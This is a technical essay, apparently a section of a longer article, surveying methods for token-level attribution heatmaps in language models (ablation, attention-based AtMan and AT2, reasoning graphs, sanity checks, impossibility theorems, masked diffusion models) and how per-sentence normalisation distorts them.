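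Tokens are often a poor unit for these experiments. Captum's language-model tutorial uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer ...", in which the tokeniser can split "Palm" into "Pal" and "m". Deleting "m" tests the model's reaction to a misspelling, and deleting the whole word leaves "Coast, FL", which is not a city. The tutorial therefore treats "Palm Coast" as one unit. It later groups the city with the state, and "Dave" with "His", so that the parts of each group change together. With the occupation, this makes three units and eight combinations, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. The tutorial recommends Shapley values because a model might predict golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, which is another case of the redundancy problem.

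Larger units require fewer runs and make the shortened texts more natural, but they give a coarser map. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of removals less well for single words than for sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. A word-level heatmap is therefore likely to need more runs and be less reliable. Sentences can also depend on each other. In their example, "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John.

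Replacing a unit instead of deleting it keeps the text grammatical, but the score then depends on the replacement. Captum's tutorial replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and finds that "Palm Coast" makes "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely than "Seattle" does. Comparing "Palm Coast" with another city could reverse this result. The tutorial suggests averaging over several cities, names and occupations, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

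Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take the list from the model itself. They compare the probability of the response given the real prompt with its average over every token that could fill the same position, weighting each token by its probability there under the model:

score = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σ P(response | prompt with token t) × P(t | rest of prompt) ]

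No one has to choose a replacement, but the sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary. The weights also limit the scores of predictable tokens. Because the real token is one of the terms, if the rest of the prompt makes it 90% certain, its score cannot exceed log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, however much the response depends on it. "Pal" before "m Coast, FL" might therefore score almost nothing. The score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt, which is reasonable, but most people would take a dark colour to mean something else.

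Noise is another alternative to deletion. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and records the fall in the probability of the predicted word. It first finds how much noise each token can take before the prediction changes, then uses the smallest of these amounts for every token. On prompts for well-known facts, averaged over six models, the method scored 1.81 for faithfulness, where zero is no better than random scores. Gradient times input, the best of the nine alternatives, scored 0.59, and covering up parts of the text scored 0.46. The faithfulness test probably favours noise, because it masks parts of the embeddings rather than removing words. Limited noise also measures only local effects, as a gradient does, so it may not show what the model would do without the word.

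### Cheaper measurements through attention

Experimenters can also leave the text intact and change how much the model attends to each token. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) do this with one forward pass per token. They multiply the chosen token's attention scores by 0.1 before the softmax in every attention head, then measure how much less likely the original output becomes. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", continued by "fries", "burgers" gets the highest saliency score. The multiplication reduces attention only where the attention score is positive. It brings a negative score closer to zero, which increases the token's weight.

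AtMan's main advantage is that it needs little more memory than an ordinary forward pass, while the gradient-based method that Deiseroth and colleagues compared it with needed more than twice as much. Its running time still grows with the number of tokens, although the passes can run in parallel. On a question-answering set where people had marked the answers in the text, AtMan had an average precision of 73.7, compared with 72.7 for the gradient-based method, the next best, and 49.5 for integrated gradients. This test assumes that the model found each answer where the annotators marked it.

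Deiseroth and colleagues say that suppressing one token at a time often fails when the input contains redundant information. Their method, AtMan, therefore also suppresses tokens whose embeddings are similar to the chosen token's. This would help with "fantastic" and "superb", but not with "lawyer" and "Palm Coast", which may be redundant for predicting golf but have little else in common.

AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced, carries out its ablations in advance. Averaging a model's attention weights gives good maps for some models and poor ones for others, partly because attention heads do different jobs. When Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of three field goals from a football report, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three numbers in the report, while others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words.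 AT2 learns how much to rely on each head:

score of a token = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θ_H a_H

Here a₁ is the average attention weight from head 1 to the token while the model writes the statement, and θ₁ is a coefficient for that head. The coefficients are the same for every text. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers blocked attention to random sets of tokens 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores tracked the changes in the statement's probability as closely as possible.

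Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes for each language model. Scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one forward pass, and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite needs 32 passes per text, so AT2 requires less computation overall after about 2,000 texts.

In tests on summarisation and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate regression to many ablations of each text. It consistently beat the gradient norm and average attention, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the models' answers to questions that required two passages. This suggests that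 the scores are useful, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful.

AT2 only predicts what ablation would show, and it ignores interactions between tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that an AT2 map for a single word cannot explain why the model wrote that word rather than another. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the attention weights at that step are the same whichever word the software picks.

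### Influence through intermediate reasoning

Language models often write out several steps before an answer, and these steps can hide the influence of the prompt. Suppose a document says a man was born in 1990 and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To explain the second sentence, ContextCite deletes parts of the document but leaves the model's first sentence in place. The model can still work out the age from that sentence, so the document may get no credit. AT2 can score the earlier steps, and the AT2 paper tests this on a reasoning model, but a map of the steps does not show which parts of the prompt they came from.

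Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the credit back through the steps. Their framework, CAGE, uses any existing method to score each generated sentence against the prompt and all earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose "He is 34 years old" takes 0.9 of its influence from "He was born in 1990" and 0.1 from the question, and the sentence about 1990 takes 0.8 from the document and 0.2 from the question. The document's share in the age is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the question's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. For longer chains, if the matrix A holds all the direct shares, the total influence is

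A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Walker and Ewetz tested faithfulness by blanking prompt sentences in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the original output became less likely. They compared five methods with and without the graph, on two models, two datasets and two versions of the measure. The graph improved the result in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. In another 40 comparisons, on maths problems with four models, it improved every result, by 16% on average. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same models and texts, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. The study shows that adding the graph improves a method, but it did not test whether the combination is better than ContextCite or AT2.

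The rescaling also loses information. If deleting any part of the prompt barely affects an intermediate sentence, perhaps because the model relied on knowledge from its training, rescaling still makes the sentence's tiny scores add up to 1. The final map then gives the prompt full credit for a step that hardly depended on it. Setting negative scores to zero removes any sign that a sentence made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend both choices by arguing that negative values would cancel each other out or grow unstable as they passed through the graph. They also found that faithfulness fell when they relaxed either rule.

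## The view that heatmaps computed after training should not be trusted

Dividing a logit among tokens and changing the input are both ways to explain a model after training. Some researchers think this is too late, because training rewards only good predictions. A trained model may therefore have no parts that match an explanation, and its response to a missing word may mean very little. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. The case against token heatmaps draws on experiments with attention and with random weights, disagreement between methods, and a theorem.

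### Altering attention without altering the prediction

Attention weights are a convenient source of heatmaps because the model already computes one for each position in the text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested them on BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions. These models produce a vector for each word, average the vectors using the attention weights, and predict from the average. An experimenter can therefore swap in different weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

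One film review in Jain and Wallace's study contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The network scored the review 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and its attention map highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed a second set of weights that emphasised other words, chiefly "was", and the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random among the words typically moved the score by only 0.006. A reader would therefore attribute the same score to different words depending on which map they saw.

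They repeated the search on other texts, looking for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the new weights were almost as different from the old ones as two sets of weights can be. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. A few words in those notes are very strong evidence of diabetes, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

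The general result probably occurs because a BiLSTM's vector at each position also contains information from the surrounding words. The vector at "was", for example, may contain the verdict on the film. Attention to that position is therefore not attention to the word "was" itself, even though a heatmap colours that word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the altered weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. They also argued that a model is unlikely to arrive at such weights by itself. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) accepts this point but adds that a model whose predictions do change with its attention is easier to interpret, because fewer explanations fit it. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the altered weights might be improbable for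 the model, and that one prediction can have several good explanations.

The reply seems right that forcing different weights on a network doesn't show that its own weights played no part. But this doesn't make the heatmap trustworthy, because the network's own weights still apply to mixed vectors. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a middle position after altering attention in trained text classifiers. They found that attention gave a noisy indication of importance, and that ranking attention weights by gradients often predicted their effects better than ranking them by size. Later work on language models has reached roughly the same position. AT2, for example, uses attention only after learning from ablations how far to rely on each head.

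### Maps of random networks

If a heatmap shows something that a model learned, then destroying what it learned should change the map. This is easy to check by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and computing the map again. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for image classifiers in 2018 and found that some maps still looked plausible after randomisation, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts. Such a map's appearance must come largely from the image and the network's architecture. A token heatmap could have the same fault if, for example, its method gave rare words high scores whatever the weights were.

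*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a neuroscience study. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Because they deliberately did not correct for the thousands of comparisons involved, the results showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper collects similar false positives from many methods for explaining neural networks and adds new ones.

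Its experiments concern probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as sentiment, from a model's internal activations. The researchers trained sentiment probes on BERT and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. This is because word embeddings contain a lot of information about sentiment and grammar, and much of it remains after passing through random layers.

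*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a related failure for sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, each of which should respond to one idea. In many settings, autoencoders scored about as well on common quality measures when the transformer had random weights as when it had been trained. A heatmap of a feature's activation can therefore look meaningful even if the language model has learned nothing.

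*Dead Salmons* proposes a statistical test as a remedy. The user computes a quality score for an explanation of the real model, repeats the analysis on B random versions, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions of the model, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them matches the real model, the p-value rises to 0.095. The suggested quality score for heatmaps is the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions.

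That choice is flawed because a random network still computes something, and a good method can describe it correctly. Leave-one-out scores perfectly match the effects of removing single tokens in any network, so p would be 1 and the test would reject a method that is exactly right about those effects. For heatmaps, it makes more sense to compare the trained and random networks' maps directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did. If the colours stay the same while the computation changes completely, at least one map must be wrong.

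Defenders of attribution can also reply that the check discredits only particular methods. A method that fails it on photographs may pass on text, and a method that passes may still be unfaithful for some other reason. *Dead Salmons* recommends treating explanations computed after training as statistical estimates, with error bars and comparisons against random networks, rather than giving up on them. These comparisons take little compute because they don't require retraining the model.

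### Disagreement between methods

A reader with two different maps of the same prediction has no obvious way to choose between them. Jain and Wallace measured how often such maps disagree on text. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. The ranges below cover the two classes in each task.

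| Texts | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes on anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

For film reviews, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 69% of word pairs in the same order. For the sports posts, agreement was barely better than chance. Agreement was much higher for the simpler network in the last column, which processes each word separately before applying attention, so the words' vectors are not mixed.

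Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention, with τ higher by more than 0.2 on average. Their τ was probably around 0.5 on a typical dataset, which means they still put a quarter of word pairs in opposite orders. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because most words in a long review hardly matter and a swap between two of them lowers τ as much as a swap between the top two. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that the same noise had not prevented high agreement in the simpler network.

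The best reply to this argument is that the methods measure different things. Leave-one-out and Shapley values gave different results for "fantastic" and "superb", for example, and neither was wrong. Such differences are a reason to label each map with what it measures. Readers can check a map labelled "fall in log-probability when this word is removed", but not one labelled "importance".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about a model's internal parts. Suppose two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A or only B reproduces the output for every X, so this test can't distinguish the explanation that only A matters from the explanation that only B matters. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the second explanation, and doing the same to B rules out the first. More varied interventions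 settled the question in this case, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will be enough.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Better labels may not help if a score cannot answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from some popular methods cannot answer a common type of question, which is how the output would respond if one feature of the input changed somewhat. For instance, a bank's customer might ask whether a higher credit score would make a loan more likely.

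The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, which may be an average over many inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

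There are also two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain the behaviour in question near the input and simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let specificity be the probability of a correct answer when the output would rise, and sensitivity the probability when it would fall, each for the least favourable model. Then for any decision rule based on the scores alone,

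specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and always answering "rise" achieves 1 and 0. By the theorem, no rule can improve on this trade-off.

Two models with a single feature show why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Model A returns x/2. Model B returns x up to 1.5 and 3 − x after that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the feature's score to be 1 in both cases. But if x increases to 2.2, A's output rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.8. The score can't show which will happen, because it depends on the whole path from the baseline to the input, while the effect of a small increase depends only on how the model behaves near the input. The general proof builds pairs of models like these for any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart.

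A plain gradient gets this example right, since it is ½ for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always succeed if the change is small enough. This reverses the usual ranking, in which integrated gradients is better than plain gradients because it is complete.

The obvious objection is that real networks are not the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to address this by analysing a simple family of one-variable functions with a randomly chosen coefficient. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images, none of them text. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing both at predicting the direction of a change and at detecting which features the output was sensitive to. Simpler local methods could do better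 on tables, but no method did well on images.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, and it might not apply to methods that are not complete or to networks whose training restricts their behaviour in some known way. Most importantly, a user can still change the feature, run the model again, and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach, and so in effect side with the researchers who measure influence by changing the input.

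The theorem applies less directly to token heatmaps than sceptics sometimes suggest. Most readers want to know what would happen without the word "fantastic", rather than what would happen if its embedding changed slightly. Removing the word means moving its embedding all the way to the baseline, and the theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range in question. So it does not prove that complete scores are useless for predicting the effects of deletions. These scores can mislead, as the Shapley values for "fantastic" and "superb" do, but experiments are needed to measure how often.

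*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it leaves no pair undecided. Suppose "fantastic" and "superb" nearly always appear together in the training data. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first word, and another an equally accurate model that relies on the second, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn about film reviews from a model. It matters less to someone checking a heatmap of one particular model, who does not need the map to hold for a different one.

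### Training a model to expect missing tokens

The sceptics' remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing tokens. Andreas Madsen and colleagues did this in 2024 with what they called faithfulness-measurable models. During fine-tuning, the last stage of training, they replaced some of the input tokens with a special mask token. If a review classifier is trained this way, masking "fantastic" shows how it behaves without the word, rather than how it responds to a kind of text that was absent from its training data.

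Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has extended the idea to all of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Julius Adebayo, who had proposed the randomisation check, supervised the project.

They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of interventions to within a chosen tolerance. If a map implies that masking "fantastic" will lower the logit by 1.2 and masking it actually lowers the logit by 1.1, the error is 0.1.
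- **Validity:** the interventions are of a kind that the model met in training.

By this standard, gradients usually fail on agreement, and deleting words or replacing them with padding fails on validity. Retraining the model on damaged texts just for the test would mean testing a different model.

Steerling meets the validity condition because it is a diffusion language model. Most language models learn to predict the next token from the complete text before it. Steerling learned to restore masked tokens. For most of its training, the software worked as follows:

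1. Divide the text into blocks.
2. Choose a masking rate for each block at random.
3. Replace that share of the block's tokens with the mask token.
4. Adjust the weights so that the model gives the original tokens a higher probability.

During training on 1.35 trillion tokens, the model was given masks in every position and in many combinations, so the mask token came to mean "no information here". When Madsen and colleagues later trained Steerling to follow instructions, they masked tokens in the user's messages as well as in the answers. The training data therefore still included masked prompts, which matters because a user's heatmap usually covers the prompt.

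Steerling's software draws token heatmaps using integrated gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. This gives the method a meaningful baseline, which text otherwise lacks, but ensures only validity. Whether the scores also meet the agreement condition depends on whether each token moves from the mask to its real embedding alone or all the tokens move together, which the published formula does not specify. If one token moves while the others stay in place, its score equals the effect of masking it, apart from numerical error. If all the tokens move together, as in standard integrated gradients, two redundant words can again score 0.5 each even though masking either one would change nothing.

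The path is also a concern in the standard version, because the model was not trained on the embeddings between the path's two ends, such as the point halfway between the mask and "fantastic". Madsen and colleagues write that the path passes through states the model was trained on, but this is true only of the ends.

Showing that the token maps agree with the model's behaviour would require masking highly scored tokens and comparing the results with the scores. The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues track during training instead concern "concepts", such as sports or a formal tone. Steerling passes its predictions through a layer of these concepts, and each logit is exactly the sum of their contributions and a remainder. After instruction training, the concepts supplied 89% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes concepts that the model formed without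 human labels, so it overstates how much a person could understand. It also doesn't show which words of the prompt activated a concept.

### The cost, and models already in use

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of open models of similar size. The averages cover seven benchmarks for the base versions and six for the instruction-trained versions, so the two columns are not comparable with each other.

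| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues report that the base model performs within about 10% of its peers' average, and the instruction-trained version about 26% below it. Neither figure shows how much interpretability alone reduces performance, because the other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training. In smaller experiments, adding the concept layer only slightly affected how performance improved with scale.

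The concept layer is irrelevant to token heatmaps, because the trained baseline comes from the masking. LLaDA, an ordinary diffusion model with no concept layer, was also trained to restore masked tokens, and it scored 61.8. However, its developers masked only the answers during instruction training, so a masked prompt may be less familiar to the finished model than to Steerling.

None of this helps a user who wants to explain a model trained only to predict the next token, as most language models in use today were. Such a model has no learned state that means "this word is missing". Adding a mask token to its vocabulary would not create one, because the new token's embedding would be arbitrary without further training. Fine-tuning with masks could give the token that meaning, but it would also change the model's weights, so the heatmaps would describe the fine-tuned model. The user would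 still have to show that the original model relied on the same words.

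## Activation times influence under per-sentence normalisation

Most users cannot retrain a model with masks, so they rely on heatmaps of the model as it is. These maps depend on both the scoring method and normalisation, which rescales the scores before they are turned into colours. Normalisation matters a good deal for maps of a single unit, such as a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. A researcher may want to see how much the unit's response to each token affected the output, but if the software divides each sentence's scores by the largest score in that sentence, the map may show only how strongly the unit responded.

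### Activation and influence

Let a_t be the unit's activation at token t, and let w_t be its influence there, meaning how much the output changes per unit of activation. The score is their product:

s_t = a_t × w_t

If a neuron's activation at "fantastic" is 4.0 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "positive", the score is 2.0 logits.

The influence can be either the gradient of the output with respect to the activation or a fixed output weight read from the model. The gradient usually differs across tokens and texts. For the fixed weight, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The dot product of that vector and a word's output vector is the number of logits each unit of activation adds to the word, and it is the same for every token in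 every text.

A fixed weight leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's contribution. It also covers only the neuron's effect on the prediction at the same position, because a neuron's response to an early word can affect a later prediction only through attention. The gradient includes these indirect effects.

A neuron's or feature's activation alone reveals little about its effect on the output, because the activation's scale is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's activations by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) avoid this ambiguity for sparse autoencoder features by multiplying each activation by the length of the vector that the feature adds. The result still doesn't show which words the feature makes more likely, because it leaves out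 the vector's direction. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly concludes that a larger activation amplifies a neuron's effect, but that whether the effect makes a given word more likely depends on the neuron itself.

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) compared activation with influence in an image classifier in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They defined a unit's influence as its gradient averaged over a chosen set of inputs. This is the ordinary gradient for a single image, but for a whole class of images it gives one number per unit, which works much like a fixed output weight. They kept only some of the units in one layer and used the reduced network to recognise a single class. Over five classes, the original network recognised 46% of the images on average, while the best reduced networks recognised 81% with units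 chosen by influence and 57% with units chosen by average activation. As few as 1% of the units could match the original network when chosen by influence, whereas activation needed at least half. The experiment ranked units by influence alone rather than by its product with activation, but it shows that a very active unit may contribute little.

### An estimate of what ablation would do

Activation times influence estimates how far the output would fall if someone ablated the unit, which here means setting its activation to zero. Let F(a) be the output when the activation is a. Like gradient times input, the score is exact for a linear model. For a language model it is a first-order estimate, which extends the slope at the present activation in a straight line to zero:

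F(a) − F(0) ≈ a × dF/da

Suppose F(a) = 2a − 0.25a² and the activation is 2. The output is 3, and ablating the activation would reduce it to 0. The slope at 2 is 1, so the score is 2 × 1 = 2, a third less than the actual effect of 3.

Researchers use the same approximation in attribution patching, which estimates the effect of giving a component's activation its value from a different prompt. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives the estimate as the gradient times the change in activation. Setting the new value to zero gives the ablation score with its sign reversed. Like other gradient methods, attribution patching takes little compute. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass can score every component for a pair of prompts.

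The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between a model's components and found an R² of 0.27, which means the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. On average, the estimates were also about twice the true size. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the adequacy of the approximation as an open problem and offers a partial answer, finding that gradients taken midway between the old and new activations usually gave better estimates than gradients taken at the old activations. In the example above, the slope at the midpoint is 1.5, which gives the correct answer of 3.

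Much of the error may come from a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of it. These studies replace activations with values from another prompt rather than with zero, so their figures are only a rough guide to the error for ablation.

### What division by the largest score removes

Per-sentence normalisation often divides each score by the largest absolute score in the sentence:

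n_t = s_t / max|s|

The strongest token always gets a value of 1 or −1, and therefore full colour, however small its score was.

If the influence is a fixed weight w, it appears in every score and also in the maximum, so it cancels:

n_t = (a_t × w) / (max|a| × |w|) = ± a_t / max|a|

Per-sentence normalisation leaves only the sign of w, so the map shows activation alone, in one hue if the weight is positive and in the other if it is negative. If the software takes absolute values before normalising, the sign is lost too.

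A simple sentiment classifier illustrates what a reader loses. Each unit's contribution to the "positive" logit is the sum of its scores over the tokens of a review. Units A and B have the same activations, but A's output weight is 0.5 and B's is 0.005.

| Token | Activation of either unit | Score for A | Score for B | Normalised score for either unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
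| fantastic | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| performance | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| ! | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Total | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.030 | – |

A multiplies the odds of "positive" by e³, or about 20, and B multiplies them by 1.03. If the rest of the evidence were evenly balanced, A would raise the probability from 50% to 95% and B would raise it to 50.7%. Yet their heatmaps are identical, and both make the unit's response to "fantastic" look important.

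The same thing happens with one unit in two sentences. Suppose A's activations for "a tolerable performance ." are 0.002, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.008. The contribution is 0.03 logits instead of 3.0, but the normalised scores are again 0.05, 1.00, 0.25 and 0.20. A reader with both maps would think A responded as strongly to "tolerable" as to "fantastic".

Real features respond weakly to loosely related text. Templeton and colleagues describe a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Per-sentence normalisation would give one of those landmarks full colour in a sentence that does not mention the bridge.

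When the influence is a gradient, normalisation removes only the part of it that all the tokens share. Suppose two tokens have activations of 4.0 and 1.0 and gradients of 0.1 and 0.8. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.8, which normalise to 0.5 and 1.0. The second token is darker despite its lower activation, so the map still shows that the unit's influence differs between the tokens. But if both gradients were a hundred times smaller, the map would not change.

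The shared part that normalisation removes can be the most important information. A researcher might use gradient times input to find out which inputs drive a neuron and, through it, the output. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for inputs that affect the output only through one neuron. Each score is the product of the input, its weight, the slope of the neuron's activation function and the neuron's influence on the output. The last two factors are the same for every input, so normalisation cancels them, and the map is the same whether the neuron decides the prediction or hardly affects it.

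A classifier with a single output turns its logit into a probability p, and the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. For the film review that Captum's model classified as positive with a probability of 0.96, that factor is about 0.04. The factor is the same for every token, so normalisation cancels it, and gradient times input gives the same normalised map whether the target is the logit or the probability. This does not hold for a language model, where each probability depends on many logits.

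### Why tests based on ranking give the same result

Dividing all the scores in a sentence by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Any test that uses only the order of tokens within a text therefore gives the same result before and after normalisation. This includes tests that delete the highest-scoring tokens first and tests that check whether a verb's subject ranks at the top. Kendall's τ, which Jain and Wallace used to compare methods, is also unaffected. A set of heatmaps could do very well on all these tests while giving units A and B the same colours.

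A test can detect the problem only if it uses the size of the scores. For example, an experimenter could pool tokens from many sentences and check whether darker tokens have larger measured effects. Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition for their masked models would also work, since it requires each score to match the effect of an intervention within a tolerance.

Another disadvantage of the maximum is that it depends on a single token. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* points out that the expected maximum of normally distributed values grows with sample size. The typical largest absolute value is about 1.8 standard deviations for ten tokens and 3.4 for a thousand, so a token whose score is one standard deviation from zero would get a colour value of about 0.55 in a short sentence and 0.29 in a long document. A single extreme score also lowers the colour values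 of the other tokens. If the review about the "fantastic" performance began with a special token that scored 20, the colour value of "fantastic" would fall from 1.00 to 0.10 even though its score had not changed.

### Published examples

*Latent Feature Attribution*, a documentation page for the relevance propagation library LXT, shows normalisation by layer. In its example, Llama 3.1 8B predicts "dogs" after the prompt "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my". At each layer, the code multiplies the activations by their gradients, adds up the products to get a score for each token, and divides the layer's scores by their largest absolute value. The result is a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer.

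Tokens can be compared safely within a column of LXT's map, where the last token, "my", has the highest relevance and the token that marks the beginning of the text has negative relevance. Comparing different columns is less safe. Suppose three tokens have scores of 10, 6 and 4 in an early layer and 18, 1 and 1 in a late one. The top score has almost doubled, but its colour is the same. The other two tokens fade both because their own scores fell and because the top score rose, and readers cannot separate these causes from the map alone. Normalisation seems unnecessary here, since relevance propagation aims to keep the total the same at every layer, so the raw scores should already be roughly comparable. The plot's colour bar runs from −1 to 1 rather than in logits.

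*Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2026) uses a per-sentence cut-off instead of dividing the scores. It scores each token by the length of its vector at layer 8 of BERT, with no influence term, and labels a token "HIGH" if its score is above the 75th percentile for its sentence. About a quarter of the tokens in any sentence will therefore be HIGH, regardless of its content or how little the scores vary.

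The published figures show how arbitrary the labels can be. In "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", the preposition "of" scores 21.38, just behind "Canada" at 21.40, but is labelled LOW because it falls below the cut-off. In "Who is the president of France?", the noun "president" scores only 21.08 but is labelled HIGH because it is above that sentence's cut-off.

The ranking is not stable either. Another table in the same study gives different layer-8 scores for the question about Canada, and there "of" ranks above both "prime" and "minister". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that layer 8 assigns the most strength to words that carry meaning. These examples support that conclusion only weakly, because the scores of most words differ by only a few per cent. The study also does not measure how the vector lengths affect any prediction.

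*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses a better scale for comparing texts, dividing a neuron's activation by that neuron's largest activation on any token in the training data. If this maximum were 5 for unit A, "fantastic" would get 0.80 and "tolerable" would get 0.008, making the difference between the two sentences obvious. However, the scale is still specific to each neuron and does not include the output weight, so if unit B had the same maximum, its map would again be identical to A's.

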